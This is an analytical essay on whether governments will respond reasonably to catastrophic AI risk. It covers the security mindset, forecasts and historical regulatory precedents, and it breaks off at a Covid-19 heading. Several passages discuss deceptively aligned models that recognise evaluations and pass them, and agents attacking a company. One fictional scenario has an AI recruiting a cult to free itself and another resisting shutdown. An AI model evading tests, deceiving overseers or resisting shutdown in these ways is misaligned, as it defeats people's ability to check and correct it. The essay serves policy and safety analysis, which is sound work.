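# Will Governments Respond Reasonably to Catastrophic AI Risk? The Evidence to December 2026

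## What the question means and how evidence can bear on it

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence will cause harm on the scale of mass deaths, the collapse of vital systems or worse. In late 2026 the leaders of two allied governments publicly disagreed about whether it deserves attention. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI was "at the tipping point" where it could start to do significant harm (Associated Press, 2026). Eleven weeks earlier the US president, Donald Trump, had called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026).

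Both men were talking about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and about the companies that train them, called frontier developers. A model that counts as frontier one year may be ordinary the next. Much of the recent alarm concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. A chatbot can explain how to change the settings on a server, but a person has to make the change, whereas an agent can log in, change the settings itself, notice that something went wrong and try another way.

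Governments and companies learn about these systems mainly through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. To measure ability, testers might give a model a practice network and count how many machines it breaks into. To study behavior, they might give it a chance to switch off the software that monitors it and watch whether it does. The results of behavior tests are much harder to interpret.

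Official discussion recognises two routes to catastrophe. One is misuse, in which people use a capable model to cause harm. The other is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) covers both routes in its four "guardrails" for an international agreement, which include ensuring that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and keeping it out of the hands of "bad actors". Some real incidents are harder to classify. When Burnham spoke, investigators believed that AI tools had enabled a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, but they had not established who was behind it. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

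The distinction matters because misuse and loss of control call for different defences. A developer can guard against misuse by screening its customers, training the model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting the model's files from theft. The model is, roughly speaking, part of that defence, but it cannot be part of the defence against loss of control because it is what people need to restrain.

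### The security mindset

This second problem seems to require the habit of thought that computer security specialists call the security mindset. *The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008) introduces it with a story about an ant farm. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, once opened an ant farm with a friend and found no ants, only a card on which the buyer writes an address so that the company can mail some. His friend was surprised that ants could be sent by mail. Schneier was interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named.

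He says engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how someone could make them fail. One of the questions he recommends as practice, which any legislator could use, is whether you could follow the letter of a law and get around its spirit.

In comments on the essay, readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. One of them, Pat Cahalan, answered, probably correctly, that engineers mostly study failures that nobody intends, such as a flood softening the soil or lightning striking a power line, while security people study failures that somebody causes on purpose.

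*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates that difference with numbers. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2,400 possible inputs, and 10^100 of them make it misbehave. A random input has about one chance in 10^2,300 of being bad, so a program that receives a billion random inputs a second will run until the end of the universe without trouble. An attacker who understands the program does not choose at random and may go straight to a bad input. Yudkowsky adds that an attacker is not strictly necessary, because any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes can push a system into states its designer never imagined. Training an AI model is such a process, because it repeatedly adjusts the model towards whatever scores well.

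His main distinction is between security mindset and what he calls ordinary paranoia. The ordinary paranoid imagines attacks and blocks them. If an intruder might read the file that holds everyone's passwords, he hides the file in a protected part of the disk, then encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. He could encrypt the key too, and go on until he had hidden seven keys in seven places. But the chances of losing each key are not independent. An intruder who has found a way to read the first two has probably found a way to read the whole disk, so the seventh key adds very little.

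The better design is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that the computer can use to check what a user types but cannot turn back into the password. An intruder who reads the entire file still has nothing that the system will accept. The system's safety therefore no longer depends on the assumption the ordinary paranoid was defending, that nobody reads the file. Yudkowsky's general advice is to explain why a system is safe using as few assumptions as possible. Extra protections are welcome as a second line of defence.

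A related habit is to distrust failures that look harmless. *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) replying to Schneier, describes companies that sent mail from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Presumably they thought that replies would go nowhere. Somebody registered the domain and began to receive bounced messages, some with bank statements and some with information about military bases in Iraq. The companies could have foreseen this by thinking hard about who might want the domain, but they could also have prevented it without foreseeing it, by using only addresses they controlled.

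This matters for AI because a model may have evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Its behaviour in the test may then be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Most product testing can ignore this possibility, since a product such as a bridge cannot detect that it is being inspected.

An invented example shows how much that can matter. An inspector thinks a model equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Safe models pass her test 95% of the time and dangerous ones 5% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it is dangerous falls from 50% to 5%. But suppose a dangerous model would recognise the test and behave well in it, so that it too passes 95% of the time. After a pass, the probability of danger is still 50%. Ten more tests of the same sort would not help, because whatever defeats one defeats them all. Real cases presumably fall somewhere in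 between, with models recognising some tests and missing others, and testing can still catch a good deal. How much a pass should reassure the inspector therefore depends on how often dangerous models recognise the test and behave well in it, which she cannot learn from the pass itself.

Yudkowsky gives an example of doing without the assumption. He recounts a conversation about an AI system that might improve itself overnight while nobody was watching. The other person thought such fast improvement unlikely, and Yudkowsky replied that nobody's safety should depend on that guess. The system should measure its own improvement and, if it passes a fixed amount, suspend itself until a programmer has checked the results. It should also use only methods that an operator has approved, instead of avoiding a list of forbidden ones. He allows that the mechanism might fail for some other reason.

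This is a demanding standard, and there are two fair complaints about applying it to governments. The first is about cost. In the comments on Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a former consultant with first-hand knowledge of fraud prevention pointed out that large firms lose some money to fraud every year, take moderate precautions and decline the elaborate ones their security experts would like. That seems reasonable, but it depends on losses being small and recoverable, and on years of experience of how large they usually are. Neither condition holds for a catastrophe that has never happened. In the dialogue itself, Yudkowsky treats novelty as raising the stakes, because the builder of a very new system has to invent best practice instead of looking it up.

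The second complaint is that there may be no design of the required kind for governments to adopt. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, came close to conceding this in late November. They wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It would be unfair to fault a government for failing to adopt a solution that does not exist, but it is fair to ask whether its rules implicitly depend on one.

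### Four questions

"Will governments respond reasonably?" combines at least four questions, and a government can do well on one and badly on another.

One question is whether the people in power take the risk seriously. Speeches are some evidence of this, but they are easy to make, so budgets are better evidence. The Associated Press put the yearly allocation of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of AISI's own budget. It also matters what drew the attention. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, argued in 2023 that governments would wake up to the danger without special prompting, and Burnham is a difficult case for that view. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* collected the commentary. The Financial Times said AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office in July, and Tom Ough of UnHerd complained that it had taken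 a cyberattack and a letter to change his mind. But the letter came from the government's own institute, so the government arguably prompted itself by setting up a body to warn it and then listening.

Another consideration is a government's authority over developers, meaning its power to compel a company to disclose what it knows, admit outside testers, or delay or withdraw a model. A voluntary commitment, which no law enforces, leaves those decisions with the company. Attention to the danger and use of authority need not go together. On 30 November Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and responsible. ABC News noted that by September Trump's administration had already temporarily banned one of the more advanced models from the American developer Anthropic. Trump called the danger a hoax while Burnham warned of it, yet Trump's government had used the stronger power. The ban shows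 that Washington can restrict a developer's model, but it is much weaker evidence that Washington would use that power against catastrophic risk in particular, given the administration's wider quarrel with Anthropic.

The security mindset raises the question of fit, meaning whether the measures address the hard part of the problem, a system that may behave well only when it is being tested. A government can take the risk seriously and still adopt measures that don't fit it. Suppose a parliament, frightened by an incident, bans within weeks the release of any frontier model that has not passed an official evaluation, with heavy fines for breaches. If a dangerous model can recognise the evaluation, the law stops only the dangerous models that are bad at recognising tests, and the official certificate falsely reassures people about the others.

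Finally, timing matters, because a sound measure does little good if it arrives after the harm, or after developers have built the systems it was meant to govern. The deadline depends on forecasts that nobody can yet verify. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Burnham hopes that the G20 group of large economies will sign an agreement on AI at its summit in November 2027. That would be at least two months after the danger could arise on Amodei's estimate, but well before it if his estimate is a few years too early. According to The Straits Times, Burnham accepted that the world could not wait for the summit.

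Earlier disasters can show how quickly officials notice a danger, what powers they take and how long they need. They are a poorer guide to fit, because a drug or a reactor does not change its behaviour when it is inspected, as an AI system might. Evidence on fit has to come from how governments test AI and what their AI laws require.

### What counts as reasonable

Even complete answers to these questions would leave room for dispute, because people disagree about which error to fear.

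Some fear that governments will do too little. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* describes a campaign, organised by the advocacy group Control AI, in which more than 100 British parliamentarians asked their government for stricter rules in December 2025. Des Browne, a former defence secretary and one of the campaign's leaders, was among those who argued that superintelligent AI, which would exceed human ability across most fields, could be the most dangerous technology since nuclear weapons. Jonathan Berry, a former AI minister, wanted binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models. The responsible ministry answered that existing regulators covered AI and that its framework could keep up.

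Others fear haste and cost. Two different positions often appear together in these objections. One is that the danger is not real. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump and his adviser David Sacks treat the alarm as manufactured, and that Sacks attributes it to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump has also asked why the heads of an industry would call for rules that might bankrupt them. The question is reasonable, but one possible answer is that they are sincerely afraid. The other position is that regulation could do harm. The Indian Express' *'A sick conspiracy'* (2026) reported that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, warned that lawmakers sometimes respond with too many rules, which could make America lose its edge over other countries. Someone can believe in catastrophic risk and still think that a particular bill would slow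 useful work, or give China an advantage, without making anybody safer.

The same event can therefore support opposite judgments. A legislature that rejects an AI bill looks negligent to Browne's side and prudent to Johnson's. Which judgment is right depends on what the bill would have prevented, at what cost, and whether the legislators had any grounds for their view of either. Both sides should count a costly rule that a dangerous system could satisfy as a failure, because it would burden every developer and provide almost no protection.

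## The 2023 forecast that governments would act, and the replies

In November 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that governments would adopt substantial AI safety rules by default. He was writing for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Many of them had worried about AI for years, and Barnett thought they assumed, without saying so, that society would ignore the danger until it was too late unless a few people who understood it did something drastic. He called this the assumption of an inattentive humanity, and he believed the news of 2023 had shown it to be false. He concluded that people worried about AI should spend less effort on getting rules adopted and more on making them good.

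Barnett connected the assumption to an older picture of how powerful AI would arrive. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky described a team of programmers who have some deep insights, go down to their basement and build an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. It would then become powerful within weeks or hours. In that story it makes sense that governments do nothing, because nobody regulates a small project in a basement. Barnett replied that companies were instead releasing ever more powerful systems in full view of the public. That seems right, since the dispute between Burnham and Trump is about systems that companies advertise.

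### Would people forget an AI disaster?

One of Barnett's main examples was *The next decades might be wild* (2022), a speculative story by Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In its 2030s section, hackers steal a drug company's AI model and publish it in the name of democracy. Somebody uses the model to design a lethal pathogen and releases it at Dubai's airport. The pathogen kills about 1,000 people before dying out, because it kills its hosts faster than it spreads. A slightly different pathogen could have killed two billion. Legislators pass no important laws, and the public has forgotten the attack a week later.

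Stranger incidents follow in Hobbhahn's scenario. An AI assistant sends messages to isolated people who live near its data centre, apparently to found a cult that will free it. A medical AI hacks a computing cluster and resists shutdown until its operators destroy the whole facility. Hobbhahn writes that people forget such news as quickly as they forget an oil spill or a cryptocurrency scam.

Stefan Schubert, commenting on the story, found this implausible. He said that people understand oil spills, and that one spill does not normally make them worry that many more will follow. He thought people would react quite differently to an AI disaster, because it would come from a new and poorly understood technology that was growing more powerful every year. Barnett thought the events of 2023 had strengthened Schubert's point.

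Schubert probably has the stronger argument, but it settles less than Barnett suggests, because the governments in Hobbhahn's story mostly do pay attention. In the same story, the public demands regulation of AI as it demanded regulation of banks after 2008. Politicians respond with laws that improve their ratings and achieve almost nothing. Companies game the rules on human oversight. A bill about auditing models expands to cover inequality and autonomous weapons, and lawmakers hesitate to hurt an industry that pays so much tax. Hobbhahn is at least as pessimistic about the quality of the laws as about the public's memory, and Barnett also had doubts about quality.

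### Barnett's evidence

By November 2023, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety and Britain had hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. Prominent AI scientists had signed a statement warning of extinction, an open letter had called for a pause in training larger models, and Congress had held a hearing on AI risk. The press was covering language models constantly. Barnett was struck that all this had happened while AI was still fairly harmless and its economic effects were tiny. The timing suggested to him that the response had been prompted by impressive language models rather than a special push by effective altruists.

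The list is weaker than it looks because it mixes acts of government (the order and the summit) with appeals from people who were already worried (the statement and the letter). If such appeals helped move governments, governments did not act entirely by default.

Barnett also gave three general reasons. First, people think ahead and often rely on well-informed experts. Second, AI capabilities will increase continuously and noticeably over years, so researchers will have time to study each generation of models and show how it can fail. Third, it is natural to care about AI not killing everyone.

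The forecast depends mostly on gradual progress, because foresight and expert advice are of little use if a dangerous ability appears within weeks. But the dangerous property also has to be noticeable. A model's programming skill shows up in its test scores, whereas a model that skilfully conceals its aims may have ordinary scores. Barnett's answer was that researchers would build "model organisms", models deliberately made misaligned for study, much as biologists breed mice with a disease. If deception turned out to be very hard to catch, these experiments would show it, and regulators would adjust.

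### The forecast in numbers

Barnett put his expectation in a form that events can test. He assigned a probability of 60% to 90% that the United States will adopt AI safety regulations before 2035 that include sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Deception means, roughly, that an AI system induces false beliefs in people and thereby gets an outcome that serves its own ends. He gave examples of what regulators might require:

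- rigorously testing the model in a simulation
- getting the model "drunk" by modifying its weights, the numbers inside it that training adjusts, and then questioning it in many different circumstances
- asking a separate "lie detector" model to evaluate its answers
- using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to look for hidden motives
- creating many slightly different copies, in the hope that one is honest and exposes the others

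Barnett joined these with "or", so a rule that required only one of them might be enough, and he did not claim that any of them was foolproof. The forecast is therefore easier to meet than the broader expectation he stated alongside it, that governments would adopt roughly the rules mainstream AI safety researchers would set if they were in charge of policy. Even so, the lower end of his range leaves a 40% chance that the United States will have no sensible rule on deception by 2035, which is high for a problem he thought might be solved without further help from his readers.

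He turned the forecast into a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. On 7 February 2026 it stood at 82%, near the top of his range, according to the list of related questions on Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* The main question on that page asked whether the United States would pass a law or issue an executive order meant to make it illegal for frontier companies to publish models with dangerous capabilities. Flawed rules would have counted if their purpose was to reduce AI risk, but Manifold still resolved the question as "no". Barnett had not predicted such a rule by 2025, but the result shows that two years of growing public attention had not produced one.

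Forecasters are less confident about a requirement that is harder to satisfy. On 5 June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus' *Mandatory GCR-focused evals for AI systems* gave a 45% chance that before 2035 the United States will require accredited bodies to evaluate certain AI systems, with a focus on global catastrophic risk. This question differs from Manifold's in several ways. For example, a law requiring developers to test their own models for deception might count on Manifold but not on Metaculus, which requires an accredited evaluator. Both forecasts predate the July attack on Hugging Face, which could have raised or lowered them.

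### The fear of bad rules

Barnett worried more about hasty regulation than about a lack of it. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998, with strong support from both parties, to crack down on copyright violations. The law banned bypassing the digital locks on copyrighted works, even for uses that infringed no copyright. Some critics say the ban discouraged cryptography research worldwide, which arguably made infrastructure less secure while barely reducing infringement.

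An AI law could easily repeat the mistake. For instance, it might forbid outsiders from attacking a model's safeguards, even though such attacks are one of the main ways to learn whether the safeguards work.

In a later exchange with a reader, Barnett said he had never understood why anyone expected very few regulations, since governments generally regulate frightening new technologies. He quoted an old joke: "We must do something; this is something; therefore, we must do this." He also quoted Yudkowsky, who had once complained that a few visible deaths from too little regulation outweigh the many silent deaths from too much.

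The reader observed that how much anyone should fear clumsy rules depends on how soon dangerous AI will arrive and how hard it will be to make safe. If it is coming soon and the technical problem is very hard, a clumsy law does little damage, because it can hardly worsen a disaster that was already coming. If there is more time and the problem is easier, the clumsy law may be the main danger. Barnett and his critics disagree about the technology at least as much as about governments.

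### No fire alarm

Six years before Barnett wrote, Yudkowsky had published a reason to expect governments to hesitate. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, who asked groups of three students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. In five of the eight groups, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those who sat with two actors pretending not to care responded only 10%.

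If three students each had an independent 75% chance of responding, at least one would respond in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), but somebody responded in only three of the eight groups. Eight groups is a small sample, although Yudkowsky says he had read a number of replications and variations. He thinks nobody wants to look panicky, so each student tries to appear calm while checking whether the others are worried, and sees only people who appear calm.

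A fire alarm solves this problem, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without looking foolish. Yudkowsky claims that there will never be such an alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. There may be warning signs, but people will always be able to argue about what they mean. After a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people could reasonably conclude that chess had been easier than it looked.

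Experts cannot reliably settle such arguments. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky also describes a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, the panel gave two tentative answers. One was that no system would score 80% or 90% on a set of language puzzles called Winograd schemas. A few months later, researchers made a big, unexpected advance on the puzzles, though the score was still below 80%.

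Some scientists had said they would believe AGI was close when an AI seemed smart to them in conversation. Years later, a reader of the essay commented that ChatGPT did seem smart in conversation, and asked whether it was therefore already an AGI or the impression was wrong. Yudkowsky had predicted this kind of argument.

Barnett's best reply is that governments can act without an alarm. In 2023 they began to act while experts still disagreed about when AGI would arrive, and leading scientists had by then made it respectable to talk about extinction. This is a good answer for cheap measures, but a weaker one when a government would have to delay a profitable model or shut down a training project, because opponents will then ask how sure anyone is of the danger and dispute the evidence again.

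There are also ways to make officials less like the students in the smoky room. One is to pay people to look for danger and report it, as Britain did when it founded AISI. A commenter on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* suggested another. People respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood, so society might choose some AI advance beforehand and train itself to respond when that advance occurs. The "tripwires" that Jonathan Berry wants for very powerful models resemble this idea. But people would have to agree on the tripwire while it still looked remote, and then keep to the agreement once it had become burdensome.

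### Tests that a deceptive model can pass

Shortly before he published, Barnett asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, which policies Habryka still expected governments not to adopt. Habryka's answer was any system of evaluations that is robust to deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves as its developers want while it has reason to, but has different aims.

FAR.AI, a research organisation, warns in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that such a model could pass its evaluations and then cause harm once deployed, perhaps by poisoning future models' training data.

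The inspector learned nothing from a pass because dangerous models passed as often as safe ones, which is an extreme case. Suppose instead that dangerous models pass less often. In this example, whose numbers are again purely illustrative, 100 of 1,000 models are deceptive, so a model picked at random has a 10% chance of being deceptive. The other 900 are safe and pass the test 95% of the time, which makes 855 passes and 45 failures. How much the inspector learns from a pass then depends on how often the deceptive models pass.

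| | If deceptive models pass 20% of the time | If deceptive models pass 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive models among those that pass | 20 of 875 (2.3%) | 90 of 945 (9.5%) |
| Deceptive models among those that fail | 80 of 125 (64%) | 10 of 55 (18%) |

A pass lowers the estimate from 10% to about 2.3% if the test catches most deceptive models, but only to about 9.5% if it misses most of them. In the second case, an official who announces that a model has passed tells the public almost nothing. Failing that test is also weak evidence, because more than four in five failures are false alarms, which gives a developer a plausible excuse for releasing a model that failed.

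More tests might help. If a model passes the good test and a second, equally good test that fails for unrelated reasons, the chance that it is deceptive is about 0.5%. If it passes ten independent tests of the bad sort, the chance is still about 6%, and about 40% of safe models would fail at least one of the ten. The true chance is probably higher than 6%, because real tests of the same sort are seldom independent. The best thing about Barnett's list is its variety, since reading a model's internal workings may succeed where questioning it fails. A rule that required several different methods could be much more useful than one that required only a simulation, though his forecast might count either.

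Barnett doubted that officials would ignore deception or that superficial tests would reassure them. He also asked what Habryka meant by "robust". He said that no government would have a robust test if that meant one that catches every deception, however minor, but that a set of tests that usually caught the most dangerous kinds would be a reasonable goal.

A commenter pointed out that Britain's new institute already planned to develop evaluations for deception, although nobody had yet found a deceptively aligned model. The commenter thought this refuted the idea that governments would ignore deception and came close to refuting the idea that superficial tests would satisfy them. The claim about ignoring deception is fair, at least for one government, but the claim about superficial tests goes too far. A plan to build tests is very weak evidence of how good the tests will be, or of how much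 officials will read into a pass.

Barnett gives a more technical answer in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He argues that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it, so people should be able to tell when a model slightly smarter than themselves is taking bad actions, and correct it in training. They could then use the corrected model to help align a smarter one, and so on. This is a reasonable hope for models that misbehave openly, but it does not answer Habryka, because a deceptively aligned model behaves well while people are watching and gives evaluators no bad action to find. They would need to see what the model does when it believes nobody is watching, or to look inside it.

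Researchers are working on both. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes one technique, in which testers ask the model whether it has answered everything as the user would expect if they had full information. The testers supply the answer "yes" themselves and check whether a lie detector registers it as a lie. It is still unclear whether detectors of this type are practical. In February 2026 FAR.AI brought together about 25 researchers, some from frontier developers and government safety institutes, to discuss how to detect and prevent deception. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) still counts this among the harder problems in AI safety. Habryka may therefore turn out to be right even if legislators are sensible.

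### Who has to prove what

Barnett considered the possibility that aligning AI is so difficult that no normal amount of regulation could be enough and the world should pause AI indefinitely. He said he saw no strong evidence for this, and one commenter replied that there was no strong evidence against it either. The commenter argued that even if governments were paying attention, they lacked a security mindset, and that the organisers of the Bletchley summit had not even put a moratorium up for discussion.

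This dispute is about the burden of proof. Barnett asks for evidence that ordinary regulation will fail, so he treats its success as the default. A security specialist would instead ask the developer to explain why the system must be safe. Barnett's approach, like the moderate precautions that large firms take against fraud, suits mistakes that people can recover from, which excludes extinction.

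But the commenter's own case had gaps. The commenter assumed that AGI leads to disaster by default, which is a large part of what the two sides dispute. The commenter also said that people accept a catastrophic risk of around 10% from AGI, at least 1,000 times what they accept from nuclear power, and that any sane regulator would therefore ban the technology. This comparison is hard to interpret because the commenter did not say which nuclear figure they meant, and a risk per reactor per year is a different kind of quantity from a single guess about a whole technology. Someone can agree that developers should carry the burden of proof without accepting the 10% figure, and a law could put that burden on developers without banning the technology.

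### Everyone expects someone else to do it

MIRI makes a more sociological objection in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025). It reports that policymakers in Washington often think the AI companies have their systems under control, while people in the industry regularly say that regulation will fix the problem. It gives the example of Google's chief executive, who called the underlying risk of human extinction "actually pretty high" but argued that the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent a catastrophe.

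That is very close to Barnett's own argument, and it shows where that argument is weak. A prediction that governments will respond may be accurate as long as nobody relaxes because of it. It could fail if developers took more risk because they expected regulation, and officials regulated less because they trusted developers.

MIRI's account is also relevant to Barnett's premise that people heed experts. Many of the best-informed experts work for AI companies, and an adviser told MIRI in June 2025 that members of Congress, with some important exceptions, generally did not seem to believe these companies when they said they were working on superintelligence. MIRI added that by August 2025 no government had come close to responding seriously.

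These are the impressions of an organisation that campaigns on the issue, and it names neither the policymakers nor the adviser. They are still useful testimony, because MIRI's staff have had many such conversations and most of Barnett's critics have not. A defender of Barnett could reply that misplaced trust is easy to correct, since officials only need to be told that the problem remains unsolved. AISI's directors told Burnham almost that in November 2026, and he seems to have listened. But this was three years after Barnett wrote, and it corrected only one government. MIRI's answer to the question in its title is that it depends on how and how soon governments get involved, and it does not claim that they will do nothing.

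### What each view predicts

Almost everyone in this debate expects some regulation, so a country passing an AI law is poor evidence for any side. The law's details and timing are more informative.

If Barnett is right, we should see governments become more involved as models become more capable, even if nobody has died. We should also see rules become stricter and broader, and regulators change their requirements when they learn that models can recognise tests. Where governments fail, it should be because their laws, like the copyright act, do a lot but are poorly targeted. It would count against him if governments relaxed their rules as models became more capable, or if a serious incident led to no binding change in the country best placed to make one.

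If the fire-alarm argument is right, each incident will start a quarrel about what it showed, and governments will delay expensive measures until the quarrel ends. A legislature that passed an expensive measure after an ambiguous warning would be good evidence against the argument. Hobbhahn's story implies a slightly different outcome, in which governments pass popular laws that companies can obey without changing very much.

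Habryka's doubt is about what the rules will accept as evidence. He would be wrong if a government required several different methods of detecting deception, with data on how often they catch models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive, and if those methods worked. A rule that mentions deception but accepts a developer's word or a single good test result would support his view. The commenter who complained about the security mindset would expect no government to make developers show that a system is safe before building it. If MIRI is right, we should expect officials to keep relying on companies' assurances. A government that used its own testers to overrule a developer would be evidence against MIRI's view.

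Barnett's numerical forecast cannot be proved wrong before 2035. The timing of a rule matters as much as its content, though. If the United States adopts a sensible rule on deception in 2034, he will have been right, but the rule will be about seven years too late if Amodei is right about when a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet.

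## What governments did about thalidomide, Chernobyl, the ozone layer and Covid-19

Barnett expected AI rules partly on the grounds that governments generally regulate frightening new technologies. Four cases give that claim mixed support. The United States passed a drug law within a year of learning what thalidomide did, and governments agreed to protect the ozone layer before anyone could identify a victim. After Chernobyl, governments quickly promised to tell each other about nuclear accidents, but they took eight years to agree on binding safety rules. The main treaty prompted by Covid-19 is still not in force.

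### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. The drug damaged embryos. An estimated 10,000 or more children were born with missing limbs and other injuries, and many of them died in infancy. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in November 1961, days after a paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, warned the company that it was linked to the birth defects.

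The United States escaped most of this because of one official, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). She received the application to sell thalidomide in September 1960. A 1938 law required evidence that a new drug was safe, but it let the company start selling after sixty days unless the agency objected. Kelsey thought the evidence was poor and kept sending the application back. Meanwhile, the American licensee gave the pills to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called testing, and the FDA later counted 17 affected children in the country.

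Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because of its prices. He already had a bill before Congress that would require companies to prove that their drugs worked, but by June 1962 a Senate committee had greatly weakened it. The Washington Post reported Kelsey's story on 15 July, and 87 days later President Kennedy signed a much stronger bill, which both houses had passed unanimously.

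The new law only partly fit the disaster. Its best-known requirement, proof that a drug works, would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Other parts were more relevant. Companies now needed the FDA's positive approval, so a drug could no longer reach the market because a reviewer ran out of time, and the law tightened control over experimental drugs. Schauer and Zeckhauser, a law professor and an economist, argue that rules written after notorious events tend to be flawed because such events are unrepresentative. The distortion in 1962 was slightly different, because the scandal got the law passed but much of its content came from a bill that Kefauver had written for other reasons.

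The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half while doing little to keep ineffective ones off the market. Others replied that the decline had started before 1962. The law requires a company to satisfy the government before it sells a drug, which is the kind of authority that Barnett's critics want officials to have over AI.

### Chernobyl

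A reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. About thirty workers and firefighters died within months, and estimates of later deaths from cancer run from a few thousand to many times that. Soviet engineers at another plant had noticed in 1983 that inserting the control rods in this type of reactor could briefly raise its power, although the rods are meant to lower it. The Soviet government said nothing publicly about the explosion until 28 April, after staff at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout.

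Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, governments adopted two conventions in Vienna. One requires a state to give notice of an accident that could spread radiation across its borders, and the other arranges help in an emergency. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report from the London policy institute Chatham House, point out that Cold War tensions had previously blocked such binding agreements. They give part of the credit to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which provided a place to negotiate. Much of the text came from voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985.

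Neither convention made any reactor safer. Governments agreed binding safety rules only in 1994, in the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and even those rely on countries reviewing one another's reports, with no penalty for a bad report. Chernobyl's three surviving reactors went back into service, and the last ran until December 2000. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment to strengthen the rules for existing plants, but governments could not agree on it and settled for a non-binding declaration.

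The difference in speed probably reflects how much governments had to do. Promising to notify neighbouring countries of an accident takes little effort and is embarrassing to refuse, whereas safety rules can force a country to rebuild or close power stations it depends on. Governments could easily do the same with AI, promising soon after an incident to report the next one but arguing for years about what developers may build.

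### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were drifting into the upper atmosphere and destroying the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. If they were right, the extra ultraviolet light would cause more skin cancer and damage crops and sea life. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but world CFC production later recovered. In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring.

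Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. As *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021) stresses, they began the phase-out long before the science was certain. The aircraft measurements that tied the Antarctic hole to chlorine came out only after the signing. Governments made the treaty easy to tighten. Scientific panels reported regularly, and members could speed up the cuts without negotiating a new treaty. By 1992 they had agreed to phase out CFCs completely in rich countries by 1996. A fund helped poorer countries switch away from CFCs, and members restricted CFC trade with countries outside the treaty. Scientists now expect ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

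The ozone layer is the best precedent for Barnett's view, but even here governments did not act entirely by default. According to *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle*, the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted its plan for the ozone layer because a petition written by Alan Miller, an environmental lawyer, compelled it to.

Industry was also able to develop substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had largely stopped looking for replacements around 1980, when the threat of further regulation faded. It resumed in 1986, when the threat returned, and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if the rules made them worth selling. Substitutes helped make the treaty possible, but companies developed them partly because a treaty was in prospect. This is mildly encouraging for AI. AISI's directors have doubts about today's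 safety techniques, and a credible threat of regulation might make developers look harder for better ones, though they may not find any.

### Covid-19

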